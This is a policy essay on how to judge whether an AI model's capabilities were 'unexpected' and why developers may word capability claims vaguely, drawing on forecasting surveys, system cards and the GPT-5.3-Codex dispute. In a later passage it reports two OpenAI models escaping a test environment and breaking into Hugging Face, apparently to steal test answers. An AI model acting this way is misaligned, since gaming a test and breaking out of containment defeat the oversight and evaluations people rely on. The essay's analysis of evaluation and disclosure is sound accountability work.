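Under the private-knowledge standard, a capability is unexpected if the people who built and tested the model had not expected it, regardless of what had been published. The evidence comes from internal records such as dated test results, forecasts and messages.

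Under the field-relative standard, a capability is unexpected if informed specialists, using the evidence then public, had not expected it. The absence of a prediction is weaker evidence of surprise here than in a system card, because specialists have no duty to write down what they expect. If nobody made a forecast and no published trend implies one, there is no record of the field's expectations to compare with the capability.

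The standard also needs a probability threshold for "expected", such as at least 5%. Applying it to the field means combining the forecasts of people who disagree. If five specialists gave a capability probabilities of 1%, 2%, 4%, 30% and 60%, it would be unexpected by the median (4%) but expected by the mean (about 19%). The median better describes the typical specialist's view, but the mean may be a better forecast if the two who gave the highest probabilities know something the others don't. Whoever applies the standard should choose between median and mean before seeing the result.

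The date at which to measure expectations depends on who discovers the capability. If an outsider finds it after release, the natural baseline is what people expected at release. If the developer announces it with the model, the model card already includes it, so the test is whether anyone expected it the day before.

### What the four combinations suggest

| Did the developer expect it? | Did the field? | Example | Likely explanation |
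|---|---|---|---|
| No, judging by its card | Yes | OpenAI's card showed o3 level with o1 in virology, and a harder version of the test put o3 ahead | Poor testing |
| Yes, in private | No | Anthropic staff used Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced what it could do | Withheld knowledge |
| No | No | Invented: a model can identify the author of an anonymous page of text, which nobody had thought to test | Shared ignorance |
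| Yes | Yes | Invented: Mythos Preview gets further through a simulated attack when a tester doubles its computing budget | No surprise |

These explanations are only the most likely ones. OpenAI may have known that o3 was better at virology than its test showed, in which case the test was only part of the problem. Neither the card nor a survey of outside specialists can establish whether OpenAI knew.

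Specialists read system cards, so when a developer publishes that it expects a capability, the field usually comes to expect it too, unless specialists don't believe the claim. It may be reasonable for a developer to keep what it knows private for a while. For example, a company that announced a new way to break into browsers before anyone could repair them would help attackers most.

A developer may still be at fault for missing a capability that the rest of the field also missed. Outsiders usually can't test a model before its release, so the developer may have been the only one who could have found it.

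In the last example, both the field and the developer put the expectation on record. AISI wrote that it expected Mythos Preview to do better with a larger budget, and Anthropic included a similar statement from outside testers in the model card.

### Reading the field's expectations from records

Expert panels provide the most direct record of what the field expected. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers about once a month, along with members of the public and "superforecasters", people who did extremely well in earlier forecasting tournaments. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a late 2025 survey that asked for the best score any model would get on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end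 of 2030. By the time the institute published these forecasts, GPT-5.2 had scored 33% on one set of problems.

The experts were clearly too pessimistic, but by less than the scores suggest. A commenter on the post pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best models at the time of the question had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. If GPT-5.2's true success rate had been 14%, it would have had about a 5% chance of solving at least five of the 15. The forecast was also for the best score by any model, which made a high score by luck more likely than it would be for a single model.

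A median of 14% also does not show how unlikely the experts thought 33% was. The panel disagreed a good deal about the longer term, too, with a quarter of the superforecasters predicting a score of at least 60% by 2030.

A 2022 tournament produced a more useful record because participants gave probabilities. According to posts by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave an AI system a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it an 8.6% chance. An AI system did so in July 2025. If "unexpected" means given less than a 5% chance, the result was unexpected to the superforecasters but not to the experts, and either group could reasonably be called "the field".

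A spring 2026 survey also shows a panel lagging behind a published trend. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of the longest software tasks, measured by how long they take humans, that any model would complete with 80% reliability in METR's tests by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview.

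This result is slightly below 3.4 hours, so it doesn't contradict the experts' forecast, but it does make the forecast look slow. Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 in just over eight months would mean doubling about every seven months. AISI calculates that METR's figures had been doubling every 4.2 months even without Mythos Preview, a pace that would have reached about 6 hours by the end of the year. Anthropic had also announced Mythos Preview almost two weeks before the survey opened, so the panel had reason to expect a jump.

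People who follow one kind of ability closely may notice faster progress sooner, but they can lag too. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), two forecasters shortened their estimates of METR's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5, and wrote that coding agents had improved faster than they expected. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes a similar experience. Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 were well above the author's expectations. He thought this might have been ordinary variation, but then Opus 4.6 beat his revised expectations as well. Several such surprises in a row, unlike a single one, are evidence more about the forecaster than about the model.

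Summaries of panel results can mislead, so it is best to check the full results. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* complains that the Forecasting Research Institute's blog post about a different survey made superforecasters look more optimistic about AI than the full report did. Good Judgment promotes human superforecasters, so it has an interest in the matter, but anyone can check the complaint by comparing the blog post with the report.

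If no panel has asked the right question, a published trend can be used instead. In late 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated that AI performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. The UK government announced that the length of cyber tasks AI systems could complete without human direction was doubling at this rate. In February 2026, AISI lowered its estimate to 4.7 months, but it describes this as an internal estimate and seems to have published it only after Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had exceeded both trends.

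Over a year, doubling every eight months multiplies task length by 2.8, while doubling every 4.7 months multiplies it by 5.9. A specialist in March who relied on AISI's published figure would have expected much less progress than AISI's own staff did. So evaluators, as well as developers, have private knowledge that a field-relative standard leaves out if it uses only public evidence.

### Claude Mythos Preview under each standard

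Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave access only to selected partners, for defensive security work. Anthropic reported in the system card that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. If a partner had used it to break into a browser the following week, that would not have been unexpected under the developer-relative standard. The more interesting question is whether anything Anthropic published before 7 April had prepared people for such a model.

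In February, Anthropic (2026) introduced its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, as strong in software engineering, agentic tasks, long-context reasoning and knowledge work, but did not list hacking. However, gu-log's blog post *Anthropic's Opus 4.6 Learned to Play Nice* (2026) quotes the Opus 4.6 card as reporting "capabilities expected to appear further in the future", apparently in its discussion of cyber tests. If that is right, Anthropic had some private timetable for these skills, and Opus 4.6 was ahead of it.

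Anthropic's post about its work with Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, is more specific. Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, and Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity. Anthropic then tested whether the model could turn the flaws it had found into exploits, or working attacks. Several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000, produced two exploits. Both worked only in a test environment that lacked some of the browser's normal protections.

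Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, but that the gap was unlikely to last "very long". A month later, it had turned the exercise into a formal test with 250 trials. Mythos Preview reliably picked out the most exploitable flaws and built working attacks. Almost all of its successes used the same two bugs, so its reliability partly reflects how exploitable those two were. Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models when Anthropic reran the test without them. Across both versions of the test, it used four different bugs to run its own code, whereas Opus 4.6 had done so with only one, and unreliably.

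By a strict reading of the developer-relative standard, Mythos Preview's skill at exploiting flaws was unexpected, because Anthropic had not said when a model would have that skill or how reliable the model would be. A reader of the Firefox post would have expected such a model eventually, but probably not within weeks. Mythos Preview's skill at *finding* flaws was not unexpected, because Anthropic had already called leading models "world-class vulnerability researchers" in the same post.

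The timing of the post complicates this. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) reported the findings on 6 March, and Anthropic staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview since 24 February. If the post came out around the same time as the article, the writer who said the gap would not last may already have seen a model that was closing it. The sentence might be a forecast based on the rate of progress, as Anthropic presented it, or a hint about something Anthropic had already tested.

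The answer is different under the private-knowledge standard. Anthropic wrote in the card that early signs during training had suggested that the model had very strong general capabilities. For the first time, it spent 24 hours checking the model for misaligned behaviour before letting staff use it widely. By 7 April the company certainly knew that the model was exceptionally good at hacking, but it did not say when it found out.

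Anthropic may well have expected a strong model without expecting it to be so strong at security. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks, and that the model's skills came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's testers were most concerned by the model's ability to turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and combine those into a complete one.

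Anthropic also compared the model with the company's own earlier progress, using a version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Recent progress was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where Anthropic divided the timeline. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to advances by human researchers. Those researchers presumably had better reason than anyone to expect an unusual model, and nobody could have learned what they knew from the trend in older scores.

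Still, internal records are not always a good guide to what a model can do. In the first weeks of use, people at Anthropic claimed several times that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. When the company checked, each contribution was smaller than it had seemed or of a different kind. An investigator who read only the early claims would think Anthropic had expected more of the model than it could deliver. Anthropic also admitted finding oversights late in its testing that might have made it underestimate the model.

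AISI's trend is an obvious baseline for the field-relative standard, and Mythos Preview was well above it using either the published or the internal doubling time. AISI's first reaction was more measured, calling the model "a step up" in an area that was already improving quickly and reporting "continued improvement" on capture-the-flag challenges. The model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

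In June, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into an index and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5, released two weeks after the announcement, was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. Epoch could not have drawn exactly this trend in April, because some of the most informative benchmarks came out later. But someone who followed the field closely in March would probably have expected an ability like this around the end of the year.

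Epoch's benchmarks mostly measure exploitation, and Epoch found the evidence on discovering vulnerabilities much less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Spending may explain the increase as much as skill does, since Anthropic was offering its partners up to $100 million in credits to look for flaws. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The startup AISLE claims that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased, though recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large codebase.

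"Mythos Preview's cyber ability" is therefore too broad a description for any of the three standards. Specialists in March would probably not have been surprised by a model that found many serious flaws, but they would have been surprised by one that could exploit them so reliably.

### Which standard is better?

The standard based on what the developer expected is easier to apply, because an official only has to read dated documents. It also places responsibility on the company that chose what to test and when to release the model. If OpenAI's system card for o3 missed an improvement that a better test revealed, OpenAI had the means to find it.

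However, a developer's publications can disagree. In the Firefox post, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.5 had been close to solving all the tasks in CyberGym, a test in which models reproduce known vulnerabilities. The Mythos Preview card gave the newer Opus 4.6 a score of only 0.67, and Mythos Preview 0.83. The post may have used a looser measure, since Epoch notes that leading models cause a crash in over 95% of tasks if crashes from the wrong vulnerability also count. Epoch uses a later figure of 74% for Opus 4.6, which would cut Mythos Preview's lead from 16 points to 9. Documents published within a few months of each other therefore give three different starting points for working out what CyberGym scores Anthropic expected.

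The more serious problem is that a developer controls its own record. If an "unexpected" capability serves as an excuse, a company benefits from testing little, because almost everything its model can do will then be unexpected. If the label triggers a duty to report or retest, the company benefits from making claims vague enough to cover any result. Either way, a developer that tests thoroughly and publishes precise expectations takes the greater risk.

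A developer has much less influence over the field-relative standard. Leaving a capability out of its system card doesn't make the capability unexpected if specialists had already predicted it from public trends, and the developer can't claim to have foreseen everything by publishing a vague warning. It still has some influence, because specialists base many of their expectations on system cards. If several large developers published low scores from weak tests, outside forecasts would fall too.

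Most specialists also lack access, but METR, Epoch AI and AISI tested Mythos Preview before or around its release, so they knew more than the rest of the field. Counting them as part of the field makes the standard depend partly on confidential results, while excluding them leaves out some of the best-informed people. A court would face a related difficulty in deciding what knowledge was accessible to a producer.

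The field's expectations also change whenever any company releases a new model. Before 7 April, a model that reliably exploited browser flaws would have been a surprise from any developer. After that date, specialists had reason to expect competitors to follow soon. If a competitor released an equally capable model in July with a card that described its cyber skills as modest, the competitor's tests would have failed badly. The developer-relative standard would reveal this failure, but the field-relative standard would not, because the field already expected such a model.

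### Two labels instead of one

A combined rule could call a capability unexpected if it falls outside *either* record and use a different label for each. "Undeclared" would mean that the developer had not stated it as expected by release. "Unforeseen" would mean that the field had not expected it on public evidence. A capability could get one label, both or neither. The examples so far would come out like this:

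| Case | Undeclared? | Unforeseen? |
|---|---|---|
| o3's better virology results | Yes | Probably not |
| GPT-5's result against penetration testers | Yes | No clear record |
| Mythos Preview's skill at exploitation | No, Anthropic described it in the card | Yes |
| The imaginary competitor in July | Yes | No |

Undeclared and unforeseen capabilities call for different responses. If a capability is undeclared, the developer should find out why its tests or its card missed it and recheck other abilities it assessed the same way. If a capability is unforeseen, the news matters most to everyone else, because other developers may have models with the same ability and network defenders may have less time than they planned for. The early version of Mythos Preview turned out to be very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber skill, so other companies had reason to check their own models.

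This also treats Anthropic more fairly than a single label would. "Unexpected" on its own could suggest that the company failed to understand its model. "Unforeseen but declared" means that the model was far ahead of the trend and that its developer reported this when it announced the model. The label doesn't show that Anthropic foresaw the ability before training or should have told people sooner.

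One objection is that counting a capability as unexpected when either record missed it will produce too many unexpected capabilities. If each record had an independent 5% chance of missing a given result, the chance that at least one missed it would be 1 − 0.95², or nearly 10%. The two records aren't independent, so the true figure would probably be lower, but cards that omit minor skills would raise it again because each of those skills would count as undeclared. The rule would need a threshold for seriousness, as drug regulators have. Requiring a capability to fall outside *both* records would reduce the number further, but it would exclude o3's virology test and the imaginary competitor, the very cases where a developer needs to improve its testing.

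If nobody recorded a forecast before a model's release, none should be inferred afterward. Nobody seems to have asked a panel before August 2025 how likely it was that GPT-5 could outscore half of a group of professional penetration testers. XBOW's surprise at its own results is some evidence of what specialists thought, but it isn't enough to call the ability unforeseen.

The best way to fill such gaps would be to ask the developer and a panel the same question before release. For example, both could estimate the probability that someone will get the model to exploit a fully updated browser within six months, using any publicly available harness. A proper scoring rule could then compare their answers. If the developer regularly did no better than people who had never used the model, its tests would add very little.

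A routine rule shouldn't rely on a developer's private knowledge, because outsiders can't check it and the developer has an incentive to remember it favourably. But before release, a developer could give an independent body a sealed copy of its internal forecast, which the body would open if someone later found a serious capability. If Anthropic had sealed one on 23 February, the day before staff began using Mythos Preview, it would now be possible to tell whether the company had expected a model that was good at hacking or only one that was good in general.

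## Why developers may keep capability claims vague

Few developers will volunteer a precise forecast, sealed or public, if a vague one serves them better. The argument that it usually does has four steps:

1. Being contradicted costs a developer something, such as its reputation, a fine or a delayed release.
2. Later findings seldom contradict a vague claim.
3. Readers punish vagueness only a little.
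4. A developer therefore does better by being vague.

The last step depends on how large the penalties are. A large enough penalty for vagueness, or a small enough penalty for being wrong, would reverse the conclusion.

### What each kind of claim costs

In this invented example, a developer can write either "nobody using a public harness will get this model to solve more than 10 of these 50 hacking challenges" or "this model may offer some help with cyber operations". There is a 20% chance that a later finding will contradict the precise claim, and a 1% chance for the vague one. A contradiction does the developer 100 units of harm in either case. The vague wording also does 5 units of harm through lost credibility, whatever happens later.

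The expected loss is 0.20 × 100 = 20 for the precise claim and 0.01 × 100 + 5 = 6 for the vague one, so the developer expects to lose 14 less by being vague. Readers would have to raise the penalty for vagueness from 5 to more than 19 before the precise claim had the lower expected loss.

Heavier penalties for being wrong make the problem worse. If the penalty for a contradicted claim were 200, the expected loss would be 40 for the precise claim and only 7 for the vague one. If the penalty were 20, the expected losses would be 4 and 5.2, so the precise claim would be the better choice. A regulator that fines developers for false claims, and does nothing else, therefore gives them a reason to claim less.

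Now suppose a rule counts any serious later finding as unexpected unless the developer had specifically stated it, and the developer also loses 100 for an unexpected finding. If the chance of a serious finding is 30%, the expected loss from the vague claim is 0.30 × 100 + 5 = 35. The expected loss from the precise claim is still 20, provided the developer's specific statements cover the serious findings.

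| | Precise claim | Vague claim |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction costs 100 | 20 | 6 |
| Contradiction costs 200 | 40 | 7 |
| Contradiction costs 20 | 4 | 5.2 |
| Cost of 100, with the rule | 20 | 35 |

Under the rule, a developer is better off making precise claims whenever the chance of a serious finding is above 15%. That chance depends on how many people are looking for one, so a developer could lower it by giving outside testers less access. It could also pad its list of stated abilities, as drug companies may pad their lists of side effects.

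### Does being contradicted cost much?

Fines alone would hardly trouble the largest developers. The maximum penalty under California's AI safety law is $1 million per violation, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety promises. OpenAI was valued at $730 billion at the time.

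A developer can contradict its own statement very publicly with little consequence. In August 2025, xAI promised not to deploy any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply to a coding model, and Gallagher mentions no penalty. Its later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%. The promise concerned models' propensity to lie and was not a forecast of their capabilities, but few statements by AI companies have been as precise or been broken as quickly.

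A stronger incentive to be vague seems to come from the consequences that companies attach to their own findings. Anthropic's old safety policy would have required the company to pause or slow down, whatever its competitors did, if it found that a model had crossed certain thresholds for weapons or automated AI research. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy, gives a personal account of the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He recalls "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, lists the same perverse incentive among the company's justifications for the change.

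Karnofsky's account is the best first-hand evidence that such an incentive exists, but he was defending a change he had pushed for, and bad incentives under the old policy support his case. He also describes pressure to answer "no", which is a definite answer. A loosely defined threshold makes that answer easier to give, because the company can say "no" without saying anything clearly false.

Karnofsky expects that Anthropic will find it easier to be honest in its new Risk Reports, because a worrying conclusion no longer has such drastic consequences. That fits the invented example, in which precise claims are the better choice when being wrong has minor consequences. But Anthropic made the consequences less drastic by dropping its implied commitment to pause. As long as a company makes the finding itself, any serious consequence will also give it a reason to avoid that finding.

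According to Gallagher, Anthropic kept its detailed commitments in its voluntary policy and published a separate, much thinner document to satisfy California's law just before the law took effect. Anthropic was thus more specific where being wrong carried no legal penalty. Ordinary caution by its lawyers would explain this just as well as a plan to escape scrutiny.

OpenAI's treatment of GPT-6 Astra is a counterexample. After deciding in August 2026 that the model might have Critical cyber capability, OpenAI required monitoring whenever anyone ran it with tools. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that this monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors, and reports that stronger security had brought "great cost and delays" to OpenAI's research. Even so, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating two days before publishing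 Astra's system card. Its *Path to Astra* is fairly specific about the ability, stating that with the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step guidance.

### How wording protects a claim

OpenAI made that announcement after its definition of Critical had been hard to apply in one case. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to steal the answers to the test they were taking. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High rather than Critical. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, reports that several specialists thought the attack seemed to meet the definition of Critical.

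Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought so too on a plain reading. But he pointed out that the definition refers to unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and it wasn't clear that the flaws used against Hugging Face were severe enough. Perhaps the models would have had to take deep control of an operating system to qualify. OpenAI didn't say whether the models met the definition, and referred instead to its ongoing review. Even a real break-in at another company left room for argument about a rating, so a better benchmark score is unlikely to settle such an argument.

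Whether a company has to test again can also depend on one vague word. In its safety framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". In February 2026, Google updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, which then scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a Google spokesperson first said that the earlier ones applied, then that Google had done additional ones. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think was already running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released with its own card a week later. Most people would call a 53-point rise material, but the framework sets no numerical threshold.

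### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project complained that OpenAI's framework required such a model to have extra safeguards against its own misbehaviour, such as deceiving staff, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place, and that this broke the Californian law, which requires large developers to follow their published frameworks.

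OpenAI had addressed the point in a note in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). The note said OpenAI had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that every model with High cyber capability needed these safeguards before internal use. OpenAI had meant to require them only when that capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods.

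In reply to the complaint, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company was confident it had complied with the law, and that neither its tests nor its internal experts had found long-range autonomy in the model (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the relevant documents and wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Gallagher reports that Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. The Midas Project added that even if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. That objection is hard to answer because OpenAI noticed the problem early enough to write about it in the card.

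OpenAI's defence depends on its claim that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. The company admits in the card that it had no robust tests for this ability and no proper threshold, so it relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a public set of tasks for coding agents. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* had already listed long-range autonomy among the areas for which OpenAI was still developing evaluations. Whether the safeguards applied therefore depended on an ability that OpenAI couldn't measure well, and outsiders could hardly prove its assessment wrong.

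The card also contains some contrary evidence. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation observed that the model kept making progress on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours and 50 million or more tokens. The centre was testing cyber skills rather than autonomy, so this doesn't refute OpenAI, but a reader could reasonably wonder how much longer the work would have to last to demonstrate autonomy. Johnston later argued that the models that attacked Hugging Face clearly had long-range autonomy. That may well be true, but those models were newer, so their behaviour can't show what GPT-5.3-Codex could do.

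The dispute supports the claim that vague wording is hard to contradict, since the two sides couldn't agree on what OpenAI had promised. No independent body could settle the question before the release, and California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. But OpenAI had to answer a public accusation that it broke the law, and a clearer sentence might have prevented that accusation.

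### When readers treat silence as bad news

Developers would gain nothing from being vague if readers assumed the worst. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed this separately in 1981. Suppose every developer knows its model's safety grade, from 1 (dangerous) to 5 (safe), with all grades equally likely. Developers can stay silent but can't lie, and each wants readers to think its model is as safe as possible.

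If no developer disclosed its grade, readers would assume the average, 3. Developers with a 4 or 5 would do better by disclosing. Readers would then know that a silent developer had a 1, 2 or 3, for an average of 2, so the developer with a 3 would disclose too. The average among the silent would fall to 1.5, and the developer with a 2 would disclose. Only the developer with a 1 would gain nothing by disclosing, so readers would take silence to mean a 1. A sceptical reader treats vague statements the same way, so "our model is somewhere between 2 and 5" counts as a 2.

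The result depends on readers being that sceptical. Suppose 60% of them treat silence as an average grade of 3, and the rest correctly work out that the silent developers have a 1 or 2. The average impression is then 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 2.4. A developer with a 2 does better by staying silent, and one with a 1 does much better.

Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that some senders can gain by staying silent even when readers are perfectly sceptical, if readers can't tell whether a sender has any information. Suppose half of the developers never tested their models and so have nothing to disclose. If the tested developers with a 1 or 2 also stay silent, the silent group consists of untested models, which make up 50% of all models and average 3, and tested ones, which make up 20% and average 1.5. The group's average is (0.5 × 3 + 0.2 × 1.5)/0.7, or about 2.6. Readers will assume that average for any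 silent developer, so those with a 1 or 2 gain by staying silent, while those with a 3 or more still disclose.

Someone reading a system card is in a position close to Dye's case. When OpenAI writes that it lacks robust tests for long-range autonomy, a reader can't easily tell whether the company knows little or has suspicions it can't yet prove. Evaluation reports seldom help readers tell the difference. Staufer and colleagues found that the 20 reports they reviewed scored lowest on explaining who had chosen and paid the evaluators (an average of 0.15 out of 2) and second lowest on the evaluators' access and resources (0.35). An AI developer also decides for itself whether to test, so it can avoid having results to disclose by not testing.

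Capabilities complicate this further because Grossman and Milgrom's argument requires everyone to agree on which news is bad. A customer may want a model that is very good at finding software flaws, while a regulator worries about the same skill. If a developer doesn't mention the skill, the model could be weak at it, which would disappoint the customer, or strong at it, which would worry the regulator, so neither can simply assume the worst.

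Still, Karnofsky hopes for something like the process that Grossman and Milgrom described. Anthropic's new policy doesn't force its Risk Reports to be good, but he thinks that if Anthropic publishes good ones and other companies commit to publishing their own, readers will compare them and those companies will have to keep up. He adds that the strength of this pressure will depend on how worried people are about AI.

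### What happens in the laboratory

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested the theory in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* In each round, one volunteer, the sender, saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and could report it truthfully or stay silent. Another volunteer, the guesser, then guessed the number. The guesser earned more the closer the guess was to the secret number, while the sender earned more the higher the guess was. According to the theory, any sender with a number above 1 should report it, and guessers should treat silence as a 1.

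In practice, senders reported high numbers and often withheld low ones. Many guessers weren't sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. Senders' beliefs about the guessers were accurate on average, and senders who expected guessers to be more trusting withheld more.

In *Complex Disclosure* (2022), the same three researchers no longer let senders stay silent. Senders had to report the secret number truthfully, but they could make it harder to read by replacing it with a string of up to 20 numbers that added up to it. Senders chose complicated reports more than half the time. This benefited them because guessers made systematic mistakes with those reports, even though every report contained enough information to find the right answer.

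Neither experiment tested vague wording itself, and guessing a number for a small payment is very different from judging an AI company. Professional readers of system cards are presumably more suspicious than the volunteers were, but they also get worse feedback, since nobody tells them a model's true capabilities afterward. The study of complicated reports is also relevant to long system cards. A developer that discloses every score in an appendix may still leave most readers with the wrong impression.

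### Puffery

Vague claims can also be legally safer. Puffery is sales talk so general or exaggerated that no reasonable buyer would rely on it, and courts usually don't treat it as a false statement of fact. In 2000, a US federal appeals court held that Papa John's slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery when used alone, because nobody can measure whether a pizza is "better". The court was stricter about the slogan when it appeared alongside specific comparisons of sauce and dough, but its rival Pizza Hut still lost because it hadn't proved that the comparisons influenced buyers.

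An English case from 1892 shows the risk of making specific claims. The Carbolic Smoke Ball Company advertised that it would pay £100 to anyone who caught influenza after using its product as directed, and that it had put £1,000 in a bank to show it was serious. When a customer caught influenza, the company argued that the promise was mere puff. The court disagreed, partly because of the deposit, and the company had to pay. It would probably have owed nothing if it had only claimed that the ball was wonderful for the health.

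OpenAI opens the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex by calling it "the most capable agentic coding model to date", and later reports that it scored 90% on CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on web applications. A competitor would find it much easier to prove the score false than the opening claim, which gives a lawyer reviewing a draft card a reason to prefer the vaguer claim. But the legal doctrine of puffery, which protects vague claims, developed around praise for products, so it may not protect a vague assurance that a model isn't dangerous. Some AI laws also have their own bans on misleading statements.

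### Is the vagueness deliberate?

There seems to be no study showing that a developer worded a capability claim vaguely to avoid being contradicted. Karnofsky describes pressure but denies that it led to unreasonable decisions. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows that OpenAI benefited from an ambiguity, but not that it wrote one on purpose. Staufer and colleagues note that companies in many industries have strong incentives to influence what evaluators report, but their scores measure how much developers disclose, not why they leave things out.

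Vague wording alone can't prove that a developer meant to hide something, because an honest developer may also have good reasons to be imprecise. Proof would probably have to come from drafts or internal messages showing, for example, that someone replaced "will not exceed 40%" with "limited" after a lawyer objected.

### Good reasons to be imprecise

Often the developer doesn't know enough to be specific. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that its models posed a low risk of helping people make weapons. Karnofsky writes that more than nine months later, after a well-resourced randomised trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

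OpenAI was in a similar position with GPT-5.3-Codex. The model passed the thresholds on all three of its cyber tests, but OpenAI considered this necessary but not sufficient for High capability, because the test networks were tidier than real ones and had no defenders. A firm yes or no would have claimed more than the evidence supported. OpenAI did explain what it was unsure about and why, which is much more useful than "cannot rule out" alone.

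The risk of misuse is another good reason to keep capability claims vague, especially in biology. One of OpenAI's tests covers all five stages of creating a biological threat and focuses on knowledge that is hard to find in print. If OpenAI published the questions its models answered correctly, it would tell attackers where the models could help them. Publishing them could also spoil the test, since later models might learn the answers in training. In 2024, Anthropic committed to publishing key information about its evaluations, "not including sensitive details".

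This is a better reason to keep methods secret than to keep conclusions vague. An attacker learns little from a sentence such as "the model outscored four-fifths of the experts". Staufer and colleagues recommend redaction as a simple and familiar way to protect sensitive details. A developer could also show the unredacted report to a regulator or an outside reviewer, who could confirm that the public summary was fair.

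Numbers can also make a claim look more certain than it is. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% on CVE-Bench, while GPT-5.2-Codex, which OpenAI had judged not consistent enough for High, scored 87%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, or 102 attempts, so the gap is about three attempts. If the attempts were independent, and OpenAI tested both models this way, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.5 points. A published threshold of 88.5% would have looked exact, but the two models would have fallen on opposite sides of it largely by luck. A "30% chance" that comes from one employee's hunch also looks more reliable than it is, unless the developer explains where it came from.

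Karnofsky adds that AI changes quickly, so a precise commitment that seemed sensible when a company made it may later force the company to spend its effort on the wrong protection. This is a fair argument for flexible promises about what a company will do, but a much weaker defence of vague statements about what a model can do, because a company that reports its current belief can still change its mind.

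### The pressure to claim more

Developers also want to sell their models, and vague claims do little to attract customers. In the invented example, the precise claim costs 14 more than the vague one, so a developer would choose it if it brought in more than 14 in extra business. This probably explains why companies publish exact coding scores on launch day, which rivals and customers can easily check. Commercial pressure can also lead developers to exaggerate, in which case later testers will find that the model does less than claimed.

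Developers can sell a model's cyber skills, but attackers can also use them. OpenAI announced GPT-5.3-Codex's High rating and, on the same day, launched a programme that gives vetted security professionals access to some of the riskier abilities. A developer in that position gains customers by specifying what its model can do for defenders, but may gain time if it stays vague about how the model could help attackers.

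If the incentive argument is right, developers probably describe abilities that attract customers more precisely than those that trigger costly safeguards, even within the same card. Researchers could check this by having people rate how specific each claim is without knowing which group it belongs to. The fairest comparison would be between coding and cyber skills, because biology needs extra secrecy.

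## What AI rules require developers to state in advance

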